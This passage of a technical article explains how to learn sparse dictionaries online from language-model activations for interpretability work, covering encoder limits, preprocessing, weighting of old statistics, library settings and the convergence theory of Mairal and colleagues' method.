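| Proximal, μ = ½, no momentum | (0, 0, 1.9) in the limit | 0.195 | 96 until only atom 3 is active |
| Matching pursuit, one atom | (0, 0, 2) | 0.200 | 1 |
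| One step, μ = ½ | (0.55, 0.75, 0.95) | 0.232 | 1 |
| One step, μ = 1 | (1.1, 1.5, 1.9) | 2.00 | 1 |

A full step gives a loss of 2, the same as the zero code, because all three atoms respond to the same part of x and the reconstruction overshoots. A top-k encoder limited to one atom would pick the third and do as well as matching pursuit.

Training improves on these codes, but only to a limited extent. In the example, a ReLU encoder should turn atom 3 on for activations along atom 3 and leave it off for activations along atom 1 or atom 2. Atom 3 equals 0.6 times atom 1 plus 0.8 times atom 2, so any linear readout that is zero or negative on atoms 1 and 2 is also zero or negative on atom 3. A negative offset lets the encoder separate them only if the strengths of the activations vary by less than a factor of 1.4.

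O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear map followed by a nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code, even where exact recovery is possible, if at least two features are active and the number of features K exceeds the number of dimensions d. The encoder computes all K readouts from d numbers, so before the nonlinearity they are confined to a d-dimensional subspace. The resulting error is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation. The theorem covers all possible sparse codes, so an encoder may still do well on the ones that usually occur.

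### What encoder codes do to the surrogate

Using an encoder to compute the codes could save time in the online method. The surrogate would still be an upper bound on the true loss, but no longer a tight one, because each term would include the encoder's error. The gap from outdated codes shrinks over time, but a longer stream doesn't remove the encoder's error.

The column update would then fit the dictionary to the encoder's codes. If the half-step code in the table went into A and B, A would record three atoms as active together where only one should be, and the update would tilt atoms 1 and 2 towards x. One would also have to add a gradient step for W or set W from D. It is safer to use an encoder's code as a starting point for FISTA, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest for computing codes after training. If FISTA then runs to convergence, the bound is tight again.

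### Whether iterative solvers are too strong

Bricken and colleagues worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features the model can't use. They argued that exact compressed sensing (recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries) is NP-hard, and a neural network certainly isn't doing that. An SAE resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features.

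Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, but LARS and FISTA solve the ℓ₁ problem, which is convex and much easier. They can still recover more than a single layer can read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that reading every feature linearly, for any combination of s active ones, takes a width that grows almost as s². Nonlinear decoding needs a width of only about s times a logarithm. Adding an offset and an activation function to the linear readout barely reduces the width needed. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that nonlinear recovery takes about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, ignoring constants. A typical width of 4,096 is between the two, so FISTA might be able to recover some features that the next layer's neurons can't read.

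In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) objects that this is a worst case. For random feature directions and a single set of active features, a linear readout succeeds with high probability at a width proportional to s log K. Vompa also cites a proof by Liu and others that transformers can implement iterative decoding similar to LISTA. The model may therefore be able to use several layers to read a feature that one MLP layer can't. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

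A weak encoder can miss or distort features the model does use. O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of encoder on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 atoms. They had GPT-4o explain 500 features from each and test the explanations. The median score was about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and an iterative sparse coding method, and 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, so the more powerful encoders didn't produce less interpretable features. However, the iterative method was poorly tuned, and a feature can be interpretable without the model using it.

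Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, found mixed evidence. They trained SAEs repeatedly and measured how much the active atoms overlapped between runs. On artificial data, the overlap was 0.49 with a one-pass encoder, 0.91 when OMP computed the codes from the same dictionaries, and almost 1 after training with a five-step encoder. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the five-step encoder cut the reconstruction error by 17%, but the overlap fell from 0.53 to 0.38. They attribute this drop to the training procedure, not the encoder's power. When they replaced the original activations with the reconstructions, the model's loss was 3.91 with five steps and 4.00 with one, so at least some of the extra information the five-step encoder preserved was useful to the model.

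Vompa ran a similar substitution test on Qwen3-4B with 32 active atoms. The model's loss rose by 0.100 with a top-k encoder, 0.041 with matching pursuit, and 0.132 with 16 rounds of iterative hard thresholding, which adjusts all coefficients and keeps the largest 32 in each round, so more computation did not reliably help. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's advantage to language model activations having a few very large coefficients, which the method subtracts first.

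The experiments most relevant to the online method are Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on artificial data. Replacing a trained SAE's encoder with FISTA barely improved recovery, because the dictionary's atoms pointed in the wrong directions. With the true dictionary, FISTA's recovery was nearly perfect. When they used FISTA during training, on a problem with 100 features in 47 dimensions, the codes' correlation with the true features reached about 0.98 with 1,000 samples. SAEs didn't reach that level even with more data. At 5,000 features, training with FISTA also failed to find the right atoms. These results suggest that good codes matter most while the dictionary is being learned, but aren't enough to learn a large one.

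None of these experiments settles the original objection. A direct test would be to change the coefficients of atoms that only an iterative solver finds and check whether the model's output changes. Valentin and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Their version of K-SVD scored about the same as SAEs on benchmarks, which they think may mean that both are close to the theoretical limits.

### Signed codes, and choosing λ or s

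The online method works with signed codes or non-negative codes like those of an SAE. For non-negative codes, soft thresholding sets negative values to zero, and LARS adds only atoms with positive correlations.

Zhu and colleagues argue that non-negative codes split concepts with two opposite sides, such as male and female, into separate atoms. Their AbsTopK encoder keeps the s entries of largest magnitude with their signs, and it improved reconstruction on four language models. Nelson and colleagues found slightly worse reconstruction on Pythia-160M (an error of 0.177 against 0.166), but dictionaries from different runs agreed more closely. However, a signed atom can also join two unrelated concepts, one for each sign.

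Allowing negative codes also affects A. With non-negative codes, its entries can only grow, whereas signed products can cancel, which may leave smaller off-diagonal entries and make the column update easier. Starting a signed run from an SAE's dictionary requires care, because such dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. These pairs are redundant once negative coefficients are allowed, and if both atoms become active, LARS has to solve a nearly singular system.

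The remaining choice is between a penalty λ and a fixed number s of active atoms. With a fixed λ, the number of active atoms varies from token to token. λ has the same scale as the correlations, so its value has to change if the activations are rescaled. A fixed s makes the amount of computation predictable and simplifies comparison with a top-k SAE, but it gives every token the same number of atoms, and the convergence proof doesn't cover it. Mairal and colleagues found the ℓ₁ penalty better behaved for dictionary learning than limits on the number of active atoms, but Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage of JumpReLU and top-k SAEs over ReLU SAEs to direct control of that number.

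LARS makes it easier to match the two settings. One can run it on a sample of activations, count the active atoms at each λ, and choose the λ at which the average is s. One has to repeat this calibration as the dictionary improves. Stopping LARS on each activation as soon as s atoms are active would give exactly s atoms every time, but each activation would have its own λ, so the surrogate would no longer correspond to a single objective.

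## Running the method on an activation stream

Mairal and colleagues tuned their settings on a million training patches cut from photographs, with dictionaries of 256 to 1,024 atoms. They could shuffle the patches beforehand, and they scaled every patch to the same norm. Activations arrive in text order, so neighbouring ones are similar, and a few have norms many times larger than the rest. Features also differ greatly in frequency. One may be present on most tokens and another on one in 100,000.

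### Layer, centre and scale

Which layer to use depends mainly on what one wants to study, but some layers are harder to learn from. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the activations' variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Pythia-1.4B it accounted for 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. This concentration comes from a small number of tokens with huge values in a few coordinates. Early layers write these values, which create attention sinks (tokens that draw attention regardless of their content).

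Such tokens are especially harmful in the online method. If an activation is c times as long as usual, its coefficients are roughly c times as large, so it adds c² times as much to A. Picozzi found a maximum norm about 15 times the median in his training data, so one such token counts as much as 225 ordinary ones. If one token in 100 were that long, those tokens would contribute about 69% of the total. A fixed λ makes this worse because long activations also tend to get many more active atoms, since the best code for 15x with penalty λ is 15 times the best code for x with penalty λ/15.

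*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a related problem in SAEs. On the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, a standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations, and a few features used up most of the sparsity budget. An iterative solver wouldn't overshoot like that, because it minimises the reconstruction error, but those tokens would still have too much weight in A.

There are several remedies:

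- **Dropping tokens.** Delisle and Tan excluded the first position of each text. This cut the main direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They also tried removing activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of Qwen activations at the layers they tested.
- **Capping norms.** Picozzi shortens every activation above roughly the 95th percentile to that length, which keeps its direction.
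- **Unit length.** Mairal and colleagues scaled every patch to length one. OpenAI did the same to activations for its GPT-2 SAEs. This discards the norm completely.
- **Removing the main direction.** Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's component along it before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B this cut the SAE's error in the remaining directions by about a third.
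- **Whitening.** This rescales the activations so that the variance is about equal in every direction. On the same model it cut the error in the remaining directions by 39%, but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value.

Capping is a sensible default here because it directly limits how much one token can add to A. If one direction still holds most of the variance afterwards, it is better to remove that direction too. The ℓ₁ penalty already prevents a related fault that Delisle and Tan found in top-k SAEs, which rebuilt the main direction from a different set of atoms in every run. On GPT-2, only 6% of the 50 most important atoms recurred in another run, and adding an ℓ₁ penalty raised this to 95%.

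One should also subtract the mean activation. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the length of the mean by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of atoms that a top-k SAE never uses at the start of training. Subtracting the mean cut that share from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, a protein model. The problem was much milder in the language models they tested.

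The mechanism they describe involves the SAE's encoder, which the online method lacks. But the online method also has no decoder offset, so its atoms would have to represent the mean. One or more atoms would then be active on almost every token, using up part of s and filling their rows of A.

In image work, "centring" usually means subtracting from each patch the average of its own pixels. The example code for SPAMS, the toolbox Mairal wrote for this method, does this. Applied to activations, the same code would subtract the average of each token's d coordinates and leave most of the mean activation across tokens in place.

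The mean and the scale must stay fixed once training starts, because A and B add up statistics from different times and a change would mix incompatible units. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) takes both from the first buffer of activations and folds them into the SAE's weights after training. For a plain dictionary trained on (x − μ)/c, the reconstruction in the original units is cDα + μ. Capping norms or scaling each token separately makes c vary between tokens, so it has to be stored for each one.

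### Shuffling and the first atoms

The method assumes independent draws from one distribution, but activations in reading order are far from independent or identically distributed. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the preceding tokens (up to 100) explain up to about 80% of an activation's variance. Activations also occupy more dimensions as the text goes on. A batch of 512 consecutive tokens therefore contains much less information than 512 tokens from different documents, and may over-represent one topic.

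The usual solution is to store activations from many texts in a buffer and draw random training batches from it without replacement. When the buffer is half empty, the language model processes more texts to refill it. With d = 768, half a million activations take 1.5 GB at four bytes per number. If they come from passages of 128 tokens, a random batch of 4,096 contains about one token per passage. The section on convergence covers what the theory guarantees when some correlation remains.

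A random sample of activations makes a poor starting dictionary, because common tokens produce many near-copies. If one word makes up 5% of the text, about 200 of 4,096 starting atoms will come from that word. It helps to scale the candidates to length one and skip any whose cosine with an atom already chosen exceeds, say, 0.9.

### Batch size and the weight of old statistics

Mairal and colleagues got the best results with 512 patches per batch. Batches of 64, 128, 256 and 1,024 did almost as well, but using one patch at a time was clearly worse. They divide each batch's contribution to A and B by the batch size.

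Larger batches save computation because each batch needs one Gram matrix and one sweep over the atoms, whatever its size. With d = 768, K = 4,096 and 32 active atoms, these two steps account for about 87% of the arithmetic for batches of 512 activations and 46% for batches of 4,096, by the operation counts in the previous section. But larger batches give fewer updates for the same number of tokens.

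The other main setting is the weight of old statistics. Before adding batch t, Mairal and colleagues multiply both A and B by

β_t = (1 − 1/t)^ρ

After t batches, batch i has weight (i/t)^ρ, the product of these factors from batch i + 1 to batch t. Setting ρ = 0 gives the unweighted method. They tried values of ρ from 0 to 25 in steps of five and found 15 best, with 10 and 20 almost as good. Weighting brought no benefit on data sets of 100,000 patches or fewer.

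Old codes can do harm when an early atom mixes two features that other atoms later separate. The old codes still use the mixed atom for both features, so their contribution to A and B keeps pulling it back towards the mixture. Without weighting, the first tenth of a run has 10% of the total weight at the end. With ρ = 15, it has almost none, and the last 4% of the batches have half the weight.

The batch weights sum to about t/(ρ + 1), so the statistics effectively average over that many recent batches, and this window grows with the run. This may be why the exact value of ρ mattered so little, since ρ = 10 averages over roughly the last 9% of the run and ρ = 20 over the last 5%. SPAMS also offers a constant decay factor, which fixes the window's length. With a factor of 0.999, the window stays at about 1,000 batches however long the run, so the dictionary never settles completely.

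Strong weighting makes the atoms of rare features more sensitive to each new example. The weighting doesn't move these atoms by itself, since multiplying A and B by the same number leaves the best dictionary unchanged. After 50 million tokens, a feature present on one token in 100,000 has had 500 examples, but with ρ = 15 they carry only as much weight as about 31 new ones. This is a reason to use a somewhat smaller ρ for activations than for image patches.

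The weighting should also start late. At t = 2 and ρ = 15, the first batch's weight is 0.00003, so A comes almost entirely from the newest batch. Mairal and colleagues advise waiting a few iterations, until A is well-conditioned.

For a data set that training passes over several times, Mairal et al. describe an alternative that drops statistics older than two passes. It keeps a second pair of matrices, A′ and B′, which accumulate the same sums as A and B. At the end of each pass, A′ and B′ replace A and B and are reset to zero, so A and B cover only the current pass and the one before it. On a stream that never repeats, a pass can be defined as a fixed number of tokens, for example 10 million. This method needs twice the memory for statistics, and it drops the oldest ones all at once.

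For small data sets, the method can also replace an activation's old code whenever the activation comes up again, subtracting the old contribution from A and B before adding the new one. This requires storing every code, which the paper describes as impractical for large data sets. However, 5 million codes with 32 active atoms each take only about 1.3 GB in sparse form.

### Unused and duplicate atoms

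Some atoms are never active or stop being active. Mairal and colleagues replace them with random elements of the training set. Simon and colleagues describe a variant for SAEs that points the replacements towards activations with large reconstruction errors. This seems better when common tokens dominate a random sample.

Replacing atom j also requires setting row j and column j of A and column j of B to zero. Otherwise the next sweep would largely restore the old atom, because the column update computes an atom from A, B and the other atoms, and the atom's current direction cancels out of the formula. Zeroing these entries is equivalent to setting the atom's coefficient to zero in every past code, so the surrogate remains an upper bound on the loss, although it may be a looser one.

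Rare features are also easy to delete by mistake. An atom that is active on one token in 100,000 has a 1.7% chance of being inactive for 100 batches of 4,096 tokens, but only a 0.005% chance for a million tokens. Counting activations over at least a million tokens is safer than applying a threshold to A[j,j], which depends on the scale of the data and shrinks as old statistics lose weight.

Duplicate atoms are harder to notice because both are active. The ℓ₁ penalty doesn't discourage them, because splitting a coefficient of 2 into 1 and 1 between two identical atoms leaves the penalty unchanged. Duplicates appear as off-diagonal entries close to 1 in the Gram matrix, which LARS has already computed. Merging atom j into atom i means adding row j of A to row i, then column j of A to column i, and adding column j of B to column i. Atom j can be replaced once its statistics are cleared.

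### Monitoring and stopping

Mairal and colleagues judged progress by the loss on held-out patches. The equivalent for activations is to set aside perhaps 10,000 from documents that are not in the stream and compute new codes for them at each check. The surrogate can't replace this test because it uses the stored codes. The size of the dictionary's steps is also a poor guide, because the steps shrink roughly like 1/t even if the dictionary is bad.

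The held-out loss can mislead if one direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. If that direction is still in the data, the error is worth logging both with and without it.

| What the log shows | Likely fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A[j,j] near zero and no activations over a million tokens | Unused atom | Replace the atom and clear its statistics |
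| Two atoms with a cosine near 1, or near −1 with signed codes | Duplicates | Merge them and replace one |
| The top 1% of tokens supply most of the sum of squared coefficients | Large-norm tokens dominate A | Cap or drop them, then restart A and B |
| Held-out loss stalls while recomputing A and B with new codes still lowers it | Old codes hold the dictionary back | Raise ρ |
| Held-out loss stalls while the loss on recent batches falls | Poorly shuffled stream or too little data | Enlarge the buffer or add documents |
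| Both losses stall and few atoms are unused | Probably converged for this K and λ | Stop, or change K or λ |

To test for outdated codes, one can pause training, build fresh matrices from about a million tokens with the current dictionary, and run a sweep on them. Rebuilding the matrices is also a good final step because it removes the remaining influence of old dictionaries.

Picozzi also recommends reporting the fraction of atoms that were active at least once, alongside the variance explained. That fraction was only 21.8% in his ordinary SAE on Pythia-410M.

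### A worked configuration

The starting values below are for GPT-2 Small at block 6, with d = 768, K = 4,096 and an average of 32 active atoms, and would still need tuning. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs of similar size on this layer, where 97% of the variance lay along one direction.

1. Run the model on passages of 128 tokens, drop the first token of each, and keep 500,000 activations in the buffer.
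2. From the first full buffer, estimate the mean. After subtracting it, find the median norm and the 95th percentile. For every later activation, subtract the mean, cap the norm at the 95th percentile and divide by the median. Then check how much variance the main direction still holds.
3. Choose 4,096 starting atoms from the buffer, skipping near-copies.
4. Start with λ = 1.2/√768, or about 0.043. Mairal and colleagues used 1.2/√d for unit-length patches, which gave them 10 to 40 active atoms. Adjust λ over the first 1,000 batches until the average is 32, then fix it.
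5. Train on 50 million tokens in batches of 4,096, with one sweep per batch. This gives about 12,200 updates.
6. Leave the first 100 batches unweighted, then use ρ = 10.
7. Every million tokens, replace atoms that have not been active since the last check. Stop replacing them after 40 million tokens, so that the last replacements have time to settle.

The number of tokens is comparable to what SAEs use. Delisle and Tan trained for 20,000 steps of 4,096 draws each, 82 million in total, from a pool of only 5 million activations. With ρ = 10, the final statistics cover about 4.5 million tokens, which would include about 45 examples of a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens.

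Every 100 batches, it is worth logging:

- the held-out loss, split into squared error and penalty
- the average number of active atoms
- the smallest, median and largest A[j,j]
- the number of atom pairs with a cosine above 0.95
- the share of squared coefficients from the top 1% of tokens

The training loop should log the number of replaced atoms at each replacement check. If that number doesn't fall during the run, K is probably too large for the data or λ is too high.

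### SPAMS and scikit-learn

SPAMS has a function called `trainDL` for this method. The general Python library scikit-learn has its own version, scikit-learn's *MiniBatchDictionaryLearning*.

| Option | SPAMS | scikit-learn |
|---|---|---|
| Default batch size | 512 | 256 (3 before version 1.3) |
| Weight of old statistics | ρ, constant decay, or an automatic rule | No parameter |
| Default starting atoms | Random training elements | Singular value decomposition |
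| Unused atoms | Automatic, can be switched off | Automatic, no parameter |
| Continuing on new data | Pass A, B and the iteration count back in | `partial_fit` |
| Access to A and B | Yes | Not documented |
| Shuffling | No documented option | Within the array supplied |
| Stopping | Iterations or seconds | Passes, change in dictionary, or smoothed cost |

Neither one centres activations across tokens, caps norms or manages a buffer, so the user has to write those parts.

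SPAMS is closer to the procedure above. One can call it on one buffer at a time and compute the held-out loss between calls. The default is the automatic rule from the 2009 conference paper, so the formula with ρ requires `modeParam=1`. Setting `modeParam=2` selects constant decay, but `rho` defaults to 1, which means no decay. The documentation describes single precision as experimental, so the buffer of 500,000 activations would be in double precision and take 3.1 GB instead of 1.5 GB.

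Several scikit-learn defaults don't suit activations, including the starting atoms. In version 1.2.1 (Debian's copy of *_dict_learning.py*), a singular value decomposition supplies at most d = 768 atoms, and the code fills the other 3,328 with zeros. Zero atoms are never active, so the first update replaces them all with random activations from the current batch plus a little noise. If the batch has 256 activations, each one becomes about 13 almost identical atoms. Supplying the starting atoms through `dict_init` avoids this.

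The same file treats an atom as unused when A[j,j] is at most 0.000001. This threshold is too high for large batches of unit-length activations if the code divides by the batch size, as Mairal and colleagues do. An atom that is active once in 4,096 tokens with a coefficient of 0.05 adds 0.0000006 to A[j,j], so the update would replace the atom immediately. Older versions of scikit-learn exposed A and B as `inner_stats_`, which made this easy to check, but the current documentation doesn't list that attribute.

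By default, `fit` also stops after 10 consecutive batches without an improvement in the smoothed cost. Those batches contain only 2,560 tokens, too few to include many of the rare features. Setting `max_no_improvement=None` and `tol=0` turns off early stopping. The default `transform` method computes codes by orthogonal matching pursuit with d/10 active atoms (76 here), even though training used LARS with an ℓ₁ penalty. Getting codes that match the training objective requires setting `transform_algorithm='lasso_lars'`.

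## What the convergence proof guarantees

Mairal and colleagues prove that the dictionary learned by the basic online method converges to the set of stationary points of the expected loss. The expected loss f(D) is the average of ℓ(x, D) over the whole distribution of activations, not just the ones seen so far. A stationary point is a dictionary from which no small permitted change lowers this loss to first order. It need not be the best dictionary, and a second run may end at a different stationary point.

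### Assumptions and results

The theorem assumes that activations are independent draws from one distribution. It also needs three more specific assumptions:

1. The activations lie in a bounded set.
2. The smallest eigenvalue of A/t stays above a positive constant κ₁. The surrogate then curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum.
3. Every sparse code is unique, with a margin. For an activation x, take all the atoms whose correlation with the residual is exactly λ or −λ. The smallest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix must be at least a positive constant κ₂, for every activation and every dictionary the algorithm visits.

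Under these assumptions, Mairal and colleagues show that three things hold almost surely, meaning with probability one:

- Successive dictionaries differ by O(1/t), that is, by at most a constant divided by t.
- The surrogate f̂_t(D_t) and the expected loss f(D_t) converge to the same limit.
- The distance from D_t to the set of stationary points goes to zero.

The dictionary itself may never converge, because steps of size 1/t can add up to any distance. They sum to about 6.9 between update 1,000 and update 1,000,000, and to another 6.9 over the next thousandfold increase. The theorem therefore allows the dictionary to keep drifting among stationary points with the same loss.

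### The proof in outline

The proof first shows that the expected loss is smooth. Because codes are unique, a small change in D changes each code only a little, and ℓ(x, D) has the gradient −(x − Dα)α^T. This formula is exact even though it leaves out the change in α, because α already minimises the loss and changing it slightly has no first-order effect.

The proof next bounds how far the dictionary can move when one activation is added. By the second assumption, moving a distance δ from the surrogate's minimum raises the surrogate by at least a constant times κ₁δ². The new activation has weight 1/(t + 1), so it changes the surrogate's slope by O(1/t). The minimum can therefore move by at most a constant divided by κ₁t.

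The main part of the proof follows the surrogate's value, u_t = f̂_t(D_t), from one update to the next. With f_t for the true average loss on the first t activations, the change u_{t+1} − u_t is the sum of three terms:

- f̂_{t+1}(D_{t+1}) − f̂_{t+1}(D_t)
- (ℓ(x_{t+1}, D_t) − f_t(D_t)) / (t + 1)
- (f_t(D_t) − f̂_t(D_t)) / (t + 1)

The first term can't be positive because D_{t+1} minimises the new surrogate, and the last can't be because the surrogate is an upper bound on f_t. Only the middle term can raise u_t, and its expected value, given everything up to time t, is (f(D_t) − f_t(D_t)) / (t + 1).

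The numerator is the difference between the expected loss and the average loss over t samples, which is typically of order 1/√t. Because D_t was fitted to those same samples, this estimate must hold for all permitted dictionaries at once, and a standard theorem on empirical processes guarantees that it does. The expected increase in u_t is then at most a constant times t^(−3/2).

These increases have a finite sum, since t^(−3/2) summed over all t is about 2.61. A non-negative random sequence with this property is a quasi-martingale, and a theorem by Fisk shows that it converges almost surely.

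The same argument shows that the sum over t of (f̂_t(D_t) − f_t(D_t)) / (t + 1) is finite. Since the sum of 1/(t + 1) is infinite, the gap between the surrogate and the true loss can't stay above a positive number forever. It also can't keep spiking briefly, because the dictionary changes too slowly. The gap caused by out-of-date codes therefore goes to zero.

The last step of the proof compares the gradients of the surrogate and the expected loss. In the limit, the surrogate is at least as large as the expected loss everywhere and equal to it at the current dictionary, D_t. Both functions are smooth, so their gradients must be equal there, or a small step in some direction would put the surrogate below the expected loss. D_t minimises the surrogate over the permitted dictionaries, so no small permitted change to D_t lowers the surrogate to first order. In the limit, the same is true of the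 expected loss.

### Whether activations meet the assumptions

Boundedness is the easiest assumption to satisfy. A transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length can receive only finitely many inputs and so produce only finitely many activations, which are therefore bounded. But the bound on the dictionary's steps grows with the square of the largest activation norm, which is another reason to cap the norms.

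The second assumption fails at the start of every run, because A has rank at most t after t activations, so it is singular until t reaches K. A few batches may be enough for 4,096 atoms, but a dictionary of 34 million atoms needs at least 34 million activations. If an atom is never active, A stays singular no matter how long the run is.

Rare atoms also make κ₁ tiny. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most its smallest diagonal entry. If an atom is active on one token in 100,000 with a coefficient of about 1, its diagonal entry in A/t is about 0.00001. The bound on the dictionary's steps contains 1/κ₁, so it is at least 100,000 times looser than with κ₁ = 1. Mairal and colleagues report that the assumption held in their experiments after a few iterations from a reasonable starting dictionary, but those dictionaries were small.

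They also repair this by adding (κ₁/2)‖D‖² to the objective, where ‖D‖² is the sum of the squared entries of D. This ridge term replaces A/t with A/t + κ₁I. Starting from A = t₀I to slow down the first iterations doesn't have the same effect, because its contribution to A/t, (t₀/t)I, shrinks to zero as t grows.

The ridge term satisfies the theorem, but it also shrinks rare and unused atoms. If κ₁ equals an atom's diagonal entry in A/t, the column update returns a vector half as long as before, so features with a frequency of one in 100,000 need a κ₁ well below 0.00001. An atom that has never been active shrinks to zero at its first update and can never become active afterwards, which makes it more important to replace unused atoms.

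Near-duplicate atoms, which learned dictionaries contain, may violate the third assumption. The Gram matrix of two atoms with cosine c has eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c. At a cosine of 0.95 the smaller eigenvalue is 0.05, and for exact duplicates it is zero. No finite sample can confirm that the smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed margin for every activation and every dictionary produced during training.

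An elastic net penalty fixes this by adding a small multiple of ‖α‖² to the ℓ₁ penalty, which makes every code unique. If two identical atoms have coefficients that total 2, the squares sum to 4 when one coefficient is 2 and the other is 0, and to 2 when both are 1, so the unique best code is the even split. The penalty is then lower with the duplicate than without it, so the elastic net slightly favors dictionaries with duplicate atoms.

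### Fixed sparsity and the practical speed-ups

The theorem doesn't cover codes with a fixed number s of active atoms. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation is (1, 1), and only one atom may be active. Either atom gives the same error, and a tiny rotation of one of them can switch the code from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The loss isn't differentiable there, so the smoothness argument fails. Mairal and colleagues say that no convergence results exist for penalties of this kind. Their analysis extends to non-negative codes, and to a cap on the sum of absolute coefficients in place of the penalty λ.

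The convergence proof covers only the basic algorithm, which processes one activation at a time, minimises the surrogate fully at each step and gives all past activations equal weight. The proof was expected to carry over to the faster variants, and later work confirms this for several of them.

Mairal's 2013 framework allows unequal weights. It requires that the weight w_t of the newest surrogate in the average never increase, that the sum of w_t be infinite, and that the sum of w_t²√t be finite. The weighting by ρ recommended for activations gives w_t of about (ρ + 1)/t, which meets all three conditions. A constant decay factor fails the third because w_t does not shrink toward zero.

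A single sweep of column updates doesn't minimise the surrogate exactly. *Stochastic regularized majorization-minimization with weakly convex and multi-convex surrogates* (Lyu, 2022) shows that exact minimisation is unnecessary if each update reduces the gap between the surrogate's current value and its minimum by at least a fixed fraction. In the worked example with two atoms, one sweep reduced this gap by about 98%. Lyu's version also allows a matrix of data at each step, so a mini-batch counts as one data point.

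None of these proofs cover replacing unused atoms. If the replacements stop, though, one can treat the dictionary at that moment as a new starting point. This is another reason to stop replacing atoms before the end of a run.

### Correlated activations

The main step of the proof fails because neighbouring activations are similar. The expected loss on the next activation equals f(D_t) only if the next activation doesn't depend on the previous ones. In the middle of a document about chemistry, the next activation comes from a much narrower distribution than that of the whole stream.

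Hanbaek Lyu, Deanna Needell and Laura Balzano extended the theorem to such data in *Online matrix factorization for Markovian data and applications to Network Dictionary Learning* (2019). They assume the data are a bounded function of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain must be able to reach every state from any other, must not cycle with a fixed period, and must have a single long-run distribution.

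The proof predicts the next loss from a more distant past rather than from the present. After 10,000 updates, for example, it can use the history up to 100 steps earlier. The chain's position at that point has little effect on its position now, so the expected loss is again close to f. This works only if the effect fades fast enough. With equal weights, it is enough that the distance to the long-run distribution shrinks like any negative power of the number of steps. Faster-changing weights require the distance to shrink faster. The assumptions about eigenvalues and unique codes remain.

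Text can fit this framework if the chain's state records the current document and the position in it, and each new document is drawn at random. Passages of exactly 128 tokens read in order would violate the aperiodicity condition, because the position repeats every 128 steps. The simplest solution is to treat each passage as one data point, since different passages are independent. A shuffled buffer that refills on a regular schedule has the same technical problem, although its activations are much closer to independent.

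The framework doesn't cover a stream whose long-run distribution changes, such as a corpus with all its code first and all its prose afterwards.

Convergence in the limit also doesn't rule out slow progress early on. Lyu, Needell and Balzano learned 100 atoms from patches of an Escher print, choosing patches either at random or by a walk that moved one pixel at a time. After a few iterations, the atoms from the walk looked more localised, probably because it had covered only part of the picture. They argue against thinning a correlated stream to make it nearly independent, because thinning discards data and never makes the stream fully independent. Shuffling the stream through a buffer doesn't discard data.

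### How fast the method converges

The 2010 theorem gives no convergence rate. Mairal's 2013 paper proves rates for convex problems, where the excess loss falls as 1/√n after n updates, or as 1/n if the loss is strongly convex. Dictionary learning is not convex, and for non-convex problems he again proves only that the limits are stationary points.

Lyu gives the first convergence rates for the non-convex case, including for correlated data. The rates are for the stationarity gap, which is the steepest first-order decrease in the loss along any permitted direction and is zero at a stationary point. The table lists upper bounds on the squared gap, omitting constants and, in the power-law entries, logarithmic factors.

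| Weight of update n | Average loss on past data | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 1/log n | 1/log n |
| n^(−3/4) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) |
| n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | about 1/(log n)² |

With the equal weights of the original method, the bound shrinks only logarithmically with the number of updates. The worked configuration for GPT-2 Small runs for 12,200 updates, and halving the bound from there would take about 149 million updates in total. With weights of n^(−3/4), halving it would take about 195,000, which is 16 times 12,200. These are worst-case bounds, and they apply to the best dictionary found so far, which need not be the last one.

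Weighting by ρ doesn't improve the logarithmic form of the bound, because (ρ + 1)/n still shrinks like 1/n. But at practical run lengths, this weight can be close to n^(−3/4). With ρ = 10, the newest batch after 12,200 updates has a weight of about 0.00090, compared with 0.00086 for n^(−3/4). The theory therefore supports giving recent batches more weight, which Mairal and colleagues had found to work in practice.

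Lyu also proves a faster rate for the expected loss, n^(−1/2), when the dictionaries stay strictly inside the permitted set. That case is of little use here because, without a ridge term, every atom in use at a stationary point has length exactly one, which puts the dictionary on the boundary. If an active atom were shorter, lengthening it would lower the loss, because the same reconstruction would need a smaller coefficient.

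Lyu's rates for dictionary learning use a result for strongly convex surrogates, but the surrogate for one activation has only rank-one curvature, αα^T, so it is not strongly convex. The rates are safest to rely on for the version with a ridge term, which supplies the missing curvature.

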